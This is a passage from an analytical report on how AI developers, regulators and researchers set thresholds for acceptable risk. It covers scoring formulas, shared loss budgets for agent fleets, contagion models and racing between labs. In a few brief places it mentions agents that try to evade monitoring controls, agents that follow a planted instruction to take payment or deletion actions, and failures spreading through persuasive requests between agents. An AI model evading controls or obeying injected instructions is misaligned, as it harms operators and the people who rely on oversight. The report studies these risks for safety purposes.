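Google DeepMind (2025) bases its framework on Critical Capability Levels and addresses risks in proportion to their severity. Its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. Several of the critical levels refer to added harm on a severe scale, but the company has not published a yearly frequency above which it considers that harm unacceptable.

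*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, whose policy has since been revised. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would score 54%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

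The percentages depend on the benchmark, which comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, a co-author. They also measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. But the low scores for risk tolerance reflect a plain omission that readers can check, and they don't depend much on how the criteria are weighted.

### NVIDIA's score for permanent hazards

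The chip company NVIDIA does give duration a number. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the company's formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency scores 1 to 4, and each of the other terms scores 0.5, 1 or 2, so the total runs from 1 to 64. A permanent hazard gets 2 for duration, but it reaches 64 only if it is also highly probable, instantaneous, random and due to a latent fault, which people can't detect in advance.

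The three hypothetical failures in the table show how the formula treats a permanent loss. NVIDIA gives no numbers for its frequency levels, so the probability ratings in the table are assumptions. Ten events a year is rated high, one event in ten years is rated low, and one in 8,800 years is rated very low. All three failures are instantaneous, random and easy to detect.

| Failure | Calculation | Score |
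|---|---|---|
| A, one hour | 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) | 25 |
| B, 100 hours | 2 × (1 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) | 15 |
| C, permanent | 1 × (2 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) | 10 |

C gets the lowest score although all three have the same expected loss over ten years. B is also hard to classify because a continuous outage of 100 hours fits none of NVIDIA's levels of duration well. The levels are transient, intermittent and permanent, and "intermittent" normally describes a fault that comes and goes.

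The range of the duration score is too narrow for the formula to protect against permanent loss. If A and C were equally frequent, C would score only 1.6 times as much as A, even though C lasts 87,600 times as long when counted over ten years. A weighted sum would give the same ratio if its exponent on duration were about 0.04. Electricity customers' answers imply exponents of around 0.6, which give long outages far more weight.

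Another problem is that the formula adds duration to speed of onset, so a fast onset can make up for a short duration. A permanent loss that develops gradually (2 + 0.5) and a momentary fault that strikes instantly (0.5 + 2) both get a severity score of 2.5. Multiplying the two numbers wouldn't solve this, since 2 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 are also equal.

Speed of onset and detectability matter mainly because they determine whether someone can stop the harm. They should therefore count towards the probability that a fault causes a loss, while duration should count towards the size of that loss. Suppose a fault that can permanently corrupt a database starts once a year. If it develops slowly and staff stop it nine times out of ten, the frequency of permanent loss is 0.1 a year. If it acts in a second and nobody can stop it, the same permanent loss occurs once a year.

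Simkin and colleagues want engineers to compare hazards across models and principles, and consider relative levels of risk far more useful than absolute ones. But their formula gets the ranking wrong. It also has no term for the number of people harmed or the amount of money lost. In their template, a disinformation hazard has an initial score of 49, which no combination in their table can produce; the nearest possible score is 48. The 49 may only be a placeholder, but apparently nobody calculated the example from the table.

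As another safeguard against a misleading score, NVIDIA sorts products into five risk categories before the detailed assessment. A product in the highest category needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. Frontier models would fall into that category, although NVIDIA wasn't developing any in August 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA emphasises domain-specific risks as well as catastrophic ones. Its single formula therefore has to cover very different hazards.

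### European law

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment, or "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A week-long blackout would not meet the last condition if engineers then fully restored the power, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. It could still meet another condition, for example if people died, as they did in the 2021 Texas blackout, which was also reversible.

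The reporting deadlines make "irreversible" harder to apply. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure within two days of learning of it, compared with ten days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. Two days into an outage, a provider may not know whether it can restore the service. A definition with a stated time period, such as "no expected recovery within 30 days", would be easier to apply. NIS2 avoids the problem for cloud providers by using a trigger based on 30 minutes of outage.

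Neither reporting duty sets a limit on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that the AI Act separately requires risk management measures for high-risk systems, after which the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical threshold for this judgement.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. Developers of models with systemic risk can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, as Stelling and colleagues explain. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and explain when it would consider a risk unacceptable. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

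According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code also requires the safety margin that many company frameworks lack. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that underestimate its abilities, and safeguards that people get around. A developer may express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate", or as ranges of probability and of damage in euros. The code lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse among the features that can make a risk systemic, but it doesn't require a stricter limit for such harm. A company could follow the format and still define tiers that give no extra protection against permanent losses.

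### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines catastrophic risk numerically, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

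HSE's limit for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency, which California's definition lacks. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 a year, and the law leaves each large developer to describe its own thresholds. An ordinary software fault that shut down hospitals for a week wouldn't meet the definition, however many people died, unless it involved one of the listed kinds of conduct. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that accumulates through thousands of small failures.

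New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill also contained a broad risk acceptance criterion, which prohibited a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Amendments in 2026 removed this prohibition and adopted California's figures, which cover smaller disasters. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

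OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, so an attack that killed 500 people could count as catastrophic under both state laws but not as severe under the company's framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. It still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

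California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, because a prosecutor can test a published limit of 1 in 10,000 a year more easily than a promise to keep risk at "acceptable levels". The law may therefore discourage companies from publishing the numbers that regulators would need to compare them.

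| Document | Frequency | Severity | Duration | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No number | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No limit | A slow harm counts only if it has no feasible remedy |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No number | "Severe", without a number | No limit | No separate limit |
| NVIDIA's formula | Four levels without numbers | No term for size | Three levels | "Permanent" gets the top duration score |
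| EU definition of a serious incident | None, because the duty concerns actual incidents | One death is enough | No limit | A disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible |
| EU code of practice | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer | No limit | One feature of systemic risk |
| California and New York | "Foreseeable and material" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | No limit | No separate limit |

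### Thresholds for harms that tests don't reveal

In 2025, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, sought to fill these gaps by recommending thresholds for intolerable risks. They also recommended that developers include a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues report that the proposal covers toxicity, deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm, which company frameworks often leave out.

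Ziosi and colleagues support the thresholds with principles and case studies, but no developer has shown in practice that the thresholds reduce harm. They also cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who sees serious difficulties in translating such harms into the language of risk management. For example, a regulator can count how often a hiring system wrongly rejects women, but a limit of 1 in 1,000 would imply that some unlawful discrimination is acceptable. It may make more sense to prohibit such harms and require violations to be corrected than to set a permitted frequency.

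### CENTRY and its risk budget

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitoring system that would estimate and control risk throughout an AI system's life. The monitor compares what the AI system receives and does with the monitor's own predictions, and infers from any mismatch whether the training data, hardware or model has become more dangerous. It can then restrict the component that appears responsible. The monitor doesn't need access to the AI system's internal workings.

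Each component has a risk budget, and the aim is to keep all three within budget for a stated number of future time steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If δ is 1%, this resembles the exceedance tolerance in Texas. Because the monitor can't observe the true risks, Banerjee and Raju prove that it meets its targets only under stated assumptions, including that its estimates of the chance of a violation are well calibrated. The paper's formal proofs and illustrative example can't show whether those assumptions hold for a deployed AI system.

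Whether a component meets its budget also depends on how the analyst divides the outage hours among components. Suppose the budgets are 5 expected hours of outage a year for data, 5 for hardware and 10 for the model. If the estimates are 4, 2 and 12, the model exceeds its budget. If the analyst attributes two of the model's hours to the hardware, the estimates become 4, 4 and 10, and every component passes. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not determine a unique division.

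CENTRY's larger weakness for permanent losses is that it defines risk as expected harm. A, B and C would each use ten hours of the budget, so the system would have no basis for treating C differently unless its designers gave permanent loss extra weight in the measure of harm. Learning from surprises also works best for faults that give some warning, and after a permanent loss without warning, the monitor has nothing left to regulate.

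### R-BED and the refusal to use one score

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out a procedure for deciding whether to authorise an AI system together with its tools, permissions and safeguards. The procedure requires a register of possible consequences that records the severity, reach, duration and reversibility of each one. Srivastava refuses to combine these into a single score, and does not convert non-financial harms into money to add them up.

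A consequence counts as high if its severity is high or severe, or if it is irreversible. The developer can't lower this classification by adding a safeguard, because the classification describes what could happen if the safeguard failed. A high consequence triggers stricter rules, such as requiring someone other than the team that built the system to supply some of the evidence, and letting the developer rely on a safeguard only after measuring its effectiveness. The developer can't fully deploy the system while an important claim about the consequence remains unresolved.

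For AI agents, Srivastava also classifies each action by how easily someone can undo it, from actions with no outside effect to irreversible ones. The operator chooses a class, and a person must approve in advance any action in that class or a less reversible one. This controls the irreversible action itself, as Nagaraj and Lee recommend, without requiring an estimate of how much harm it might eventually cause.

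A rule that puts every irreversible harm in the high class may be too broad. A refund agent can't unsend an embarrassing email to a customer, so the rule would put that email in the same class as the destruction of a medical archive. Sunstein makes this objection to precaution in general. A minimum size of loss would help here too, although someone would have to choose that size.

R-BED uses numbers where tests can support them. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Showing the same for C's frequency of 1.14 in 10,000 a year would take about 26,000 system-years without a permanent loss. Srivastava would record a claim as unresolved if it lacked enough evidence, instead of substituting an estimate.

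Two safeguards that share a weakness can fail together. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, both fail 2% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% if they are not. R-BED uses the higher figure unless the developer demonstrates independence. For each high consequence, the developer must also show whether it could withstand at least one severe scenario that includes the failure of a shared component, but doesn't have to estimate the scenario's probability.

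Srivastava hasn't tested whether the procedure leads to better decisions, but works through an invented example of a refund agent and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor. The proposal usefully shows how a developer could treat irreversibility as a separate question, but it provides no evidence on what the extra checks would cost or how many losses they would prevent.

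### Whether developers should publish numbers

Critics of numerical limits argue that nobody can estimate the relevant probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some risks, such as loss of control, have no relevant history, and that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. The uncertainty grows when an estimate combines several guesses. For the cyberattack limit, a developer might need to estimate the number of criminal groups, the share that would use its model, the share that would get past its safeguards, their chance of success, and the chance that a successful attack causes $1 billion in damage.

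Suppose that each of these five estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate could plausibly be wrong by a factor of about 12 in either direction, so a developer that wanted to be confident of meeting a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would need a best estimate of about 1 in 12,000. If all five err in the same direction, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of 243, and the developer would need a best estimate of 1 in 243,000. A published figure of 1 in 2,000 would be below the limit, but the true risk could still exceed it.

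Supporters of explicit limits reply that a company accepts some level of risk whether or not it publishes a number. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies without a stated tolerance set one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and that outsiders find an implicit tolerance difficult to scrutinise. Suppose 200 people a year try to obtain dangerous instructions from a model. A filter that blocks 95% of them lets ten through, and a more expensive one that blocks 99% lets two through. A company that chooses the cheaper filter accepts eight more successful attempts a year to save money. Publishing the limit would let outsiders question it and notice if the company later relaxed it.

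The supporters' argument for setting a limit is strong, but it doesn't make the estimate more reliable. In the filter example, the company can count the attempts but can only guess how much harm each successful one causes. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies start using risk thresholds now but rely mainly on capability thresholds until the estimates improve. Regulators could also require developers to publish the range of each estimate and the assumption that affects it most, so that readers can see how much of the estimate rests on evidence.

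A limit can also be clear even if nobody knows whether a system meets it. R-BED's "unresolved" status allows for this, but someone must still decide who bears the burden of proof. If developers have to show that the risk of permanent loss is below 1 in 10,000 a year, they may be unable to release any powerful model, because they can't gather tens of thousands of system-years of evidence before release. If regulators have to show that the risk is above the limit, they face the same shortage of evidence, and the model stays in use until a loss occurs. For repairable outages, a regulator could let the developer operate while it collects data. For a permanent loss, the first data point may be the event that the limit was supposed to prevent, so the developer would have to rely on physical safeguards instead.

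## How harm spreads across AI systems in models and simulations

The two safeguards in R-BED that fail together because they share a weakness are a small example of common-cause failure, which can also affect whole services. Suppose ten AI services are each down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten are down at once with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is less than a trillionth of a second a year. Now suppose a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a single cause that stops all ten, such as a fault in a model they all use. All ten are then down at once about 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year.

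Each service is still up 99% of the time in both cases, so both give the same result under a limit on each service's downtime. The difference matters to a customer who buys from several services to protect against outages. The table shows how long such a customer would have no working service.

| Services the customer can use | Hours a year with none working, independent failures | Hours a year with none working, a tenth of downtime shared |
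|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 0.009 (about 30 seconds) | 8.8 |
| 10 | Practically none | 8.8 |

When services can fail from a shared cause, the first backup removes nearly all the downtime that any number of backups could remove. To reduce downtime further, the customer has to find a service that doesn't depend on the same model, data centre or software. Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures that have a shared cause the beta factor. It is hard to estimate from experience because joint failures are rare. An average of nine hours of downtime a year may come from a single 90-hour outage once a decade, which a customer with five years of records would probably never have seen.

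### When a failure keeps spreading

Failures can also pass from one system to the next. For example, an AI agent that has received a corrupted file may send it to other agents, which send it on. Whether such a failure dies out depends mostly on the branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each failed agent passes it to. If each agent is linked to ten others and a failure crosses a link 8% of the time, the branching ratio is 0.8.

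Nagaraj and Lee apply a standard result about random networks to a large fleet of agents. If the branching ratio b is below 1, a failure reaches only a few agents, 1/(1 − b) on average, however large the fleet is. If b is above 1, the failure may still die out early, but otherwise it reaches a share S of the whole fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−bS)

| Branching ratio | Agents that one failure reaches |
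|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 on average |
| 0.8 | 5 on average |
| 1.2 | 31% of the fleet, unless it dies out early |
| 1.5 | 58% of the fleet, unless it dies out early |
| 2 | 80% of the fleet, unless it dies out early |

S is also the chance that a failure starting at a random agent spreads widely. With a ratio of 1.2 and 10,000 agents, about two-thirds of failures stay small, and the rest each reach about 3,100 agents. A few small incidents are therefore weak evidence that a fleet is below the threshold.

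One agent can pass a failure to another by exploiting a shared password or tool, or by making a request that looks authorised. Nagaraj and Lee show that the branching ratios for these two routes add up if an agent spreads the failure equally well whichever way it caught it. In a fleet with a ratio of 0.8 through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion, a failure would reach about five agents by the first route alone and fewer than two by the second alone. Each route looks safe by itself, but the combined ratio is 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, and a security team that tests only the technical links would miss this.

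Operators can limit contagion by dividing a fleet into isolated segments. With 1,000 agents and a branching ratio of 1.5, a failure that spreads reaches about 580 agents. With ten segments of 100 agents each, the failure reaches at most about 58, because it can't leave the segment where it started. This calculation assumes that agents replace the links they lose to other segments with new ones inside their own. If they don't, the branching ratio falls to 0.15 and a failure rarely spreads.

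Segmenting the technical links does not limit contagion by persuasion if all the agents can still exchange messages. The benefit of segmentation also depends on the failure starting in one place. An attacker who starts a failure in each of the ten segments can reach 580 agents again, and a faulty update to a model that every agent uses starts a failure in every segment at once.

The formulas describe very large fleets whose links are random. Real systems often have hubs, such as a login service that everything else depends on, and a failure that reaches a hub can spread widely even if the average branching ratio looks safe. Nagaraj and Lee call their paper preliminary and their parameters illustrative. Nobody has measured a real fleet's branching ratio well enough for a regulator to set a limit on it, although an operator could already count how many agents each agent can contact.

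### A loss that a larger fleet doesn't dilute

Banks and insurers depend on independent losses averaging out. If 10,000 agents each have occasional accidents of their own, the average loss per agent barely changes from year to year. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this stops working when the agents share a model. As the fleet grows, the average loss per agent in the worst years approaches a floor:

floor = m + M × p/s

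Here m is an agent's average loss from its own accidents, M is the loss per agent when the shared model fails, p is the yearly chance of that failure, and s is the share of worst years in the average. The formula holds if p is no larger than s.

Suppose that each agent loses an average of $50 a year through its own accidents, and that once in 1,000 years a fault in the shared model costs $100,000 per agent. The expected loss is $150 per agent a year. Over the worst 1% of years, the average loss per agent is 50 + 100,000 × 0.001/0.01, or $10,050. Adding agents doesn't reduce this average, and it increases the fleet's total loss. Without the shared fault, the worst-year average for a large fleet would be close to $50 per agent.

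Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for insurers in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. In the same example, the standard deviation of the average claim would be about $3,200 per agent, 21 times the expected loss, however many agents the insurer covered. They conclude that insurers would have to cap or exclude such losses, buy reinsurance, or rely on a public backstop. These options determine who pays for the loss but do not reduce it.

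Nagaraj and Lee find two ways to lower the floor for irreversible actions, assuming, as in their theorem for a single agent, that review comes too late. The operator can remove agents' ability to take the action or reduce the share of agents that the shared fault affects. The two measures are interchangeable in their formula. If a shared fault would make half of the exposed agents delete a client's records, halving the number of exposed agents lowers the floor as much as removing permission to delete from half of them, and doing both cuts it to a quarter.

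But the formula assumes that agents outside the shared exposure have no fault in common. An operator who moves agents to another model usually exposes them to that model's faults. For example, an operator might run 1,000 agents on one model, 400 of which can each delete records worth $1 million. Once in 1,000 years, a fault in the model causes half of the 400 to delete their records. The operator could instead spread the 400 agents over four models that fail separately, each once in 1,000 years.

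| | 400 agents on one model | 100 agents on each of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a shared fault | 1 in 1,000 | About 4 in 1,000 |
| Deletions in one event | 200 | 50 |
| Expected loss a year | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Average over the worst 1% of years | $20 million | $20 million |
| Average over the worst 0.1% of years | $200 million | $50 million |

Using four models instead of one makes the largest loss smaller but losses more frequent. The expected loss stays the same, and so does the average over the worst 1% of years, because faults are so rare that this 1% contains all of them in both cases. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much extra weight a large loss gets. It clearly helps when the surviving systems can take over from the failed ones. If the 200 deleted records are separate archives that nobody can restore, losing 50 of them four times as often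 is no better on average. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting shared dependence on any single foundation model and removing dangerous permissions, and the second recommendation is the stronger one for permanent losses.

### Agents that follow each other

Agents may respond to each other as well as to a shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that if each agent passes on half of its peers' average behaviour, every loss in the fleet doubles, including the floor. This imitation raises the average loss but doesn't by itself create bad years, because the agents' own accidents still average out before other agents imitate them.

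Average losses rise if agents imitate each other more under stress. Suppose agents lose an average of $50 each before any imitation, and pass on 20% of their peers' behaviour in normal times and 80% in a crisis. The fleet's average loss is then $62.50 in normal times and $250 in a crisis, even if every agent runs on a different model. Separating the agents into groups would help only if each group faced its own crises, but some crises, such as a market crash, affect every group.

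Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the stress effect is a conjecture. They cite Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a herding test that finance professionals had taken earlier. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But models instructed to maximise profit started to follow the crowd when it was profitable. How much agents imitate therefore depends partly on their operator's instructions, and nobody has yet tested whether they imitate more in a crisis.

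### One account for fifty purchasing agents

Agents can also cause a large joint loss when none of them is faulty or copying another, if each reacts sensibly to the same news. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a company with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders. The company tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable losses per trading day. A supplier's price alert then makes it rational for every agent to buy at once.

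The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. In calm periods, each agent proposes an order with a probability of 0.0005 per step, so the whole fleet proposes about 24 orders a day. During the 50 steps after the alert, the probability rises a hundredfold, adding about 125 more. A typical order is worth $15,000, and the company recovers 75% of that on average if the purchase was a mistake.

Mohammadi compared two kinds of control in 300 runs. The first checked each order by itself against the $50,000 cap and the agent's frequency limit. Every order passed, yet total losses exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that tolerance. The second added a shared account and blocked any order that would take the account over $250,000. No run then exceeded the tolerance, and losses averaged about 0.48 of it. Even with no failures in 300 runs, the chance of exceeding the tolerance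 could still be as high as 1.3%.

The account charges each action for the loss that remains after recovery and compensation. Nobody knows this amount in advance, so Mohammadi uses a cautious estimate that the actual loss should exceed only 5% of the time. For these purchases, the estimate is 52% of the order's value. A $20,000 order therefore uses $10,400 of the budget, although its average loss is only $5,000. After 24 such orders the account is full, and the company has spent $480,000 with an expected loss of $120,000, or 0.48 of the limit. The margin in the results therefore comes directly from the cautious estimate.

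Several design choices keep agents from spending the same allowance twice or setting their own charges. Software outside the agents identifies each action and looks up its charge. It reserves the amount before the action, then confirms the charge or refunds it if the agent cancels. An order goes through only if the agent's account, its workflow's account and the company's account all have room for the charge. If the software can't identify an action, it uses the highest charge that could apply. Mohammadi also simulated agents that tried to evade the controls, and the shared account limited the damage much better than separate checks did.

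The gap between the two controls widens as the fleet grows. With separate checks, losses stayed within the limit for ten agents but reached 9.7 times the limit for 200 agents and 48 times for 1,000, or about $12 million. The shared account held losses near 0.48 times the limit at every size. The figure of 48 mostly reflects the number of agents, since 20 times as many agents place 20 times as many orders, and 20 × 2.4 is 48. If the limit grew in proportion to the fleet, losses would be 2.4 times the limit at every size. But starting more copies of an agent doesn't increase a company's ability to absorb losses, so a fixed limit is the more realistic assumption.

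A circuit breaker that stops the fleet once losses reach the limit works less well, because stopping after an irreversible loss has been observed can only prevent later ones. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker registered them instantly, and at 2.2 times when it registered them 50 steps late, which is almost as bad as having no shared control.

### Useful work that the account refuses

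The account keeps losses low by blocking orders, including some that would have been good. With a budget equal to the tolerance, all routine orders before the alert went through, but only 14% of the orders in the burst did. After the burst, even routine purchases had to wait until the budget refilled.

A larger budget allows more work but adds risk. Actual losses average 48% of the charges, so a budget of twice the tolerance would bring the expected loss almost up to the tolerance, and some runs would exceed it by chance. In the simulation, up to 33% of runs exceeded the tolerance with a budget that size. A company that finds the account too restrictive therefore can't raise the budget without giving up most of the protection.

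Letting someone approve exceptions worked better. When an authority could approve up to 50 extra actions per period, 93% of the work after the burst went ahead, and exposure rose by $75,000. Mohammadi records this added exposure separately, as a risk that the company knowingly accepted. The simulated loss can then exceed the original limit, so the approving authority needs a limit of its own.

The period a budget covers matters as much as its amount. If the $250,000 budget refills every trading day, a company could use up to $62.5 million of it over 250 days, with about $30 million in expected losses, without breaking the rule. This may be acceptable for bad purchases, but a hospital that accepted one permanently lost patient record a day would also need a yearly account.

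### Wrong and correlated prices

The shared account guarantees only that the sum of the charges stays within the budget. Whether losses also stay within it depends on how large the charges are. Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget, and when Mohammadi tried each, losses exceeded the limit in nearly the same share of runs (32% with halved charges). The account showed no sign of the error. When charges were four times the correct level, only 5% of the proposed value went ahead. Mohammadi still recommends erring toward charges that are too high, because people complain when their orders fail, which quickly reveals the mistake.

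Correlation is harder to correct. The event that makes all the agents buy may also make the purchases harder to reverse, because every other company is cancelling orders with the same supplier. When the simulation included this effect, average recovery during the burst fell from 75% to 25%. A $20,000 order then loses $15,000 on average, but the account is still charged only $10,400. If all 24 orders that fill the account came during the burst, the expected loss would be $360,000, well above the limit. Because some orders come earlier, the limit held in some runs, but it failed in 59% of them.

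Raising the prices during the burst helps only if the software detects the problem almost immediately. With a delay of five steps in a burst of 50, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs. With a delay of ten, the correction had no effect because the agents had already filled the account at the old prices. An operator could instead price every action as if a crisis were under way, but that would waste most of the budget on normal days.

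The simulation assumes that agents act together, and Mohammadi looked for evidence of this in 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. An agent's external action, such as a payment or a deletion, depended much more on the task than on the agent. When agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction, 84% of them on average took the same external action. This supports the assumption of correlated behaviour but doesn't show how large the losses would be, since the tests involve no real suppliers or money.

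The rest of the evidence has similar limits. Mohammadi tested the accounting in a simulation, with prices derived from the same distributions that produced the losses. A real company would have to learn its prices from past orders. This is feasible for purchases, because receipts and refunds show how much money came back. But a company has no such record for an archive it has never lost, and some losses can't be expressed in dollars. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for money, data and availability in such cases. An insurance payment would then reduce the charge for lost money but not for a lost archive.

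### How hard different actions are to undo

A shared account needs a value for each type of action, and insurers have begun to consider what those values might be. Xu and colleagues rate the irreversibility of each type of agent action from 0 to 1. The table gives some of their default ratings.

| Type of action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0.00 |
| Changing a file whose earlier versions are saved | 0.10 |
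| Adding to a database that allows rollback | 0.20 |
| Changing a file with no saved versions | 0.60 |
| Deleting something that can be restored | 0.70 |
| Sending an email | 0.80 |
| Completing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Deleting permanently | 1.00 |

They multiply irreversibility by a weighted sum of four other numbers: how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, how early in the task the action comes, and how clearly the agent would be to blame. An action with an irreversibility of zero therefore always scores zero. NVIDIA's formula adds duration to speed of onset, so a duration of zero does not by itself make the score zero.

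In one example, an agent repairs a program and then updates a company's live database. Six of its ten actions only read files. Editing the program, with an irreversibility of 0.15, scores 0.08, and updating the database, at 0.90, scores 0.62. The update raises the estimated chance of a failure from about 6% to 23%. Under the example's rule, software would stop the agent for a check just before the update, while the loss can still be prevented, because the chance of failure would exceed 15% and the action would be hard to undo.

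The scale is useful for choosing which actions to check, but it doesn't measure the share of value lost. Permanent deletion scores only 1.4 times as much as a deletion that the operator can reverse. But if a backup restores 99% of a database, the remaining loss is a hundredth of what it would be without one, and Mohammadi's account would record it in that proportion. Xu and colleagues include the value of the customer's assets at a later step, and they tell operators to change the defaults where backups or approvals make an action easier to reverse. An operator who copied the scores directly into a shared account would still give permanent losses too little weight compared with repairable ones.

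Xu and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents. Checking an action only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the check meant reviewing 19% of the runs, and it reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of runs by 72%. A simpler rule that flagged every deletion, database change and financial action meant reviewing 26% and left larger losses. More accurate insurance premiums did not change the losses. Insurers have no record of claims for AI agents yet, so Xu and colleagues wrote rules to set the dollar amounts, using public incidents as a guide. An expert review of 300 of the resulting labels accepted 295, which supports the reasoning behind the labels but not the dollar amounts.

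### Why a limit for each company doesn't bound the total

Like the purchasing agents, AI developers can each stay within their own limit while the industry as a whole takes on more risk than anyone would have approved. If each company may run a cumulative hazard of 0.05 while it develops a new generation of AI, the chance of a catastrophe is about 5% with one company, 14% with three and 39% with ten. A regulator that licenses another company in effect raises the total risk the industry is allowed to take.

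Competition adds to the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research on stronger models. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the business of all. Each company still gains from arriving early, because it earns its profits sooner and is more likely to become the market leader. With three companies, each counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates for the industry.

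Gan calculates how much a one-month delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before companies will accept it. Three companies acting together would require a reduction of 0.0025. When they race, each requires 0.083, which is 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the contest for leadership, and only a small part from companies ignoring the harm to each other.

The scenario takes its 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's example.

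| Arrangement among three companies | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All race | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule, and the others respond | 57% |
| A common rule that delays development by at most 12 months | 47% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest continues | 33% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 6% |

In a model of three companies, when a strict limit slows only one responsible company, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to stronger models from 50% to 35%. The industry then gets only 27% of the risk reduction it would get if the same limit applied to all three.

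More rivals also make each company hurry. In the main version of his model, Gan holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given pace, so adding a company affects the risk only by changing how fast they all go. The chance of catastrophe still rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four. In another version, each new company adds its own hazard. Companies may then slow down as more join, but the total risk still increases in all the cases he calculated, from one company to five. A binding limit on each company's hazard would curb the hurrying but would not stop the number of companies from growing.

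Rules about safety effort don't bound the total either. In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Part of the benefit is lost because the companies respond by putting 75% of their computing power into stronger models. Gan applies this to the White House accord of September 2026, which asks six companies for internal controls, audits and board oversight but doesn't restrict how fast they develop. In his model, the accord can make development safer but won't slow the race.

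These percentages depend heavily on the scenario. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on stronger models and then chose the strength of the contest to match, so the model isn't evidence that companies race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the common rule would lower it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The common rule also serves the companies' joint profits. It leaves out the customers who would wait 69 months for a system that could have come in 18, and everyone outside the industry whom a catastrophe would harm. The direction of the result is more dependable than its size, because it follows from companies sharing the danger but not the prize.

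Gan describes an arrangement that would remove the motive to race without imposing a limit. If all companies immediately published their findings about stronger models, nobody could get ahead, and in his model they would choose on their own the pace that a common rule would set. He notes that real companies would publish late, keep some research private and inform foreign rivals. Nagaraj and Lee's results suggest that companies building on the same published methods are also more likely to share the same flaw, so a slower race could come with a larger common-cause failure.

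### Dividing a total among companies

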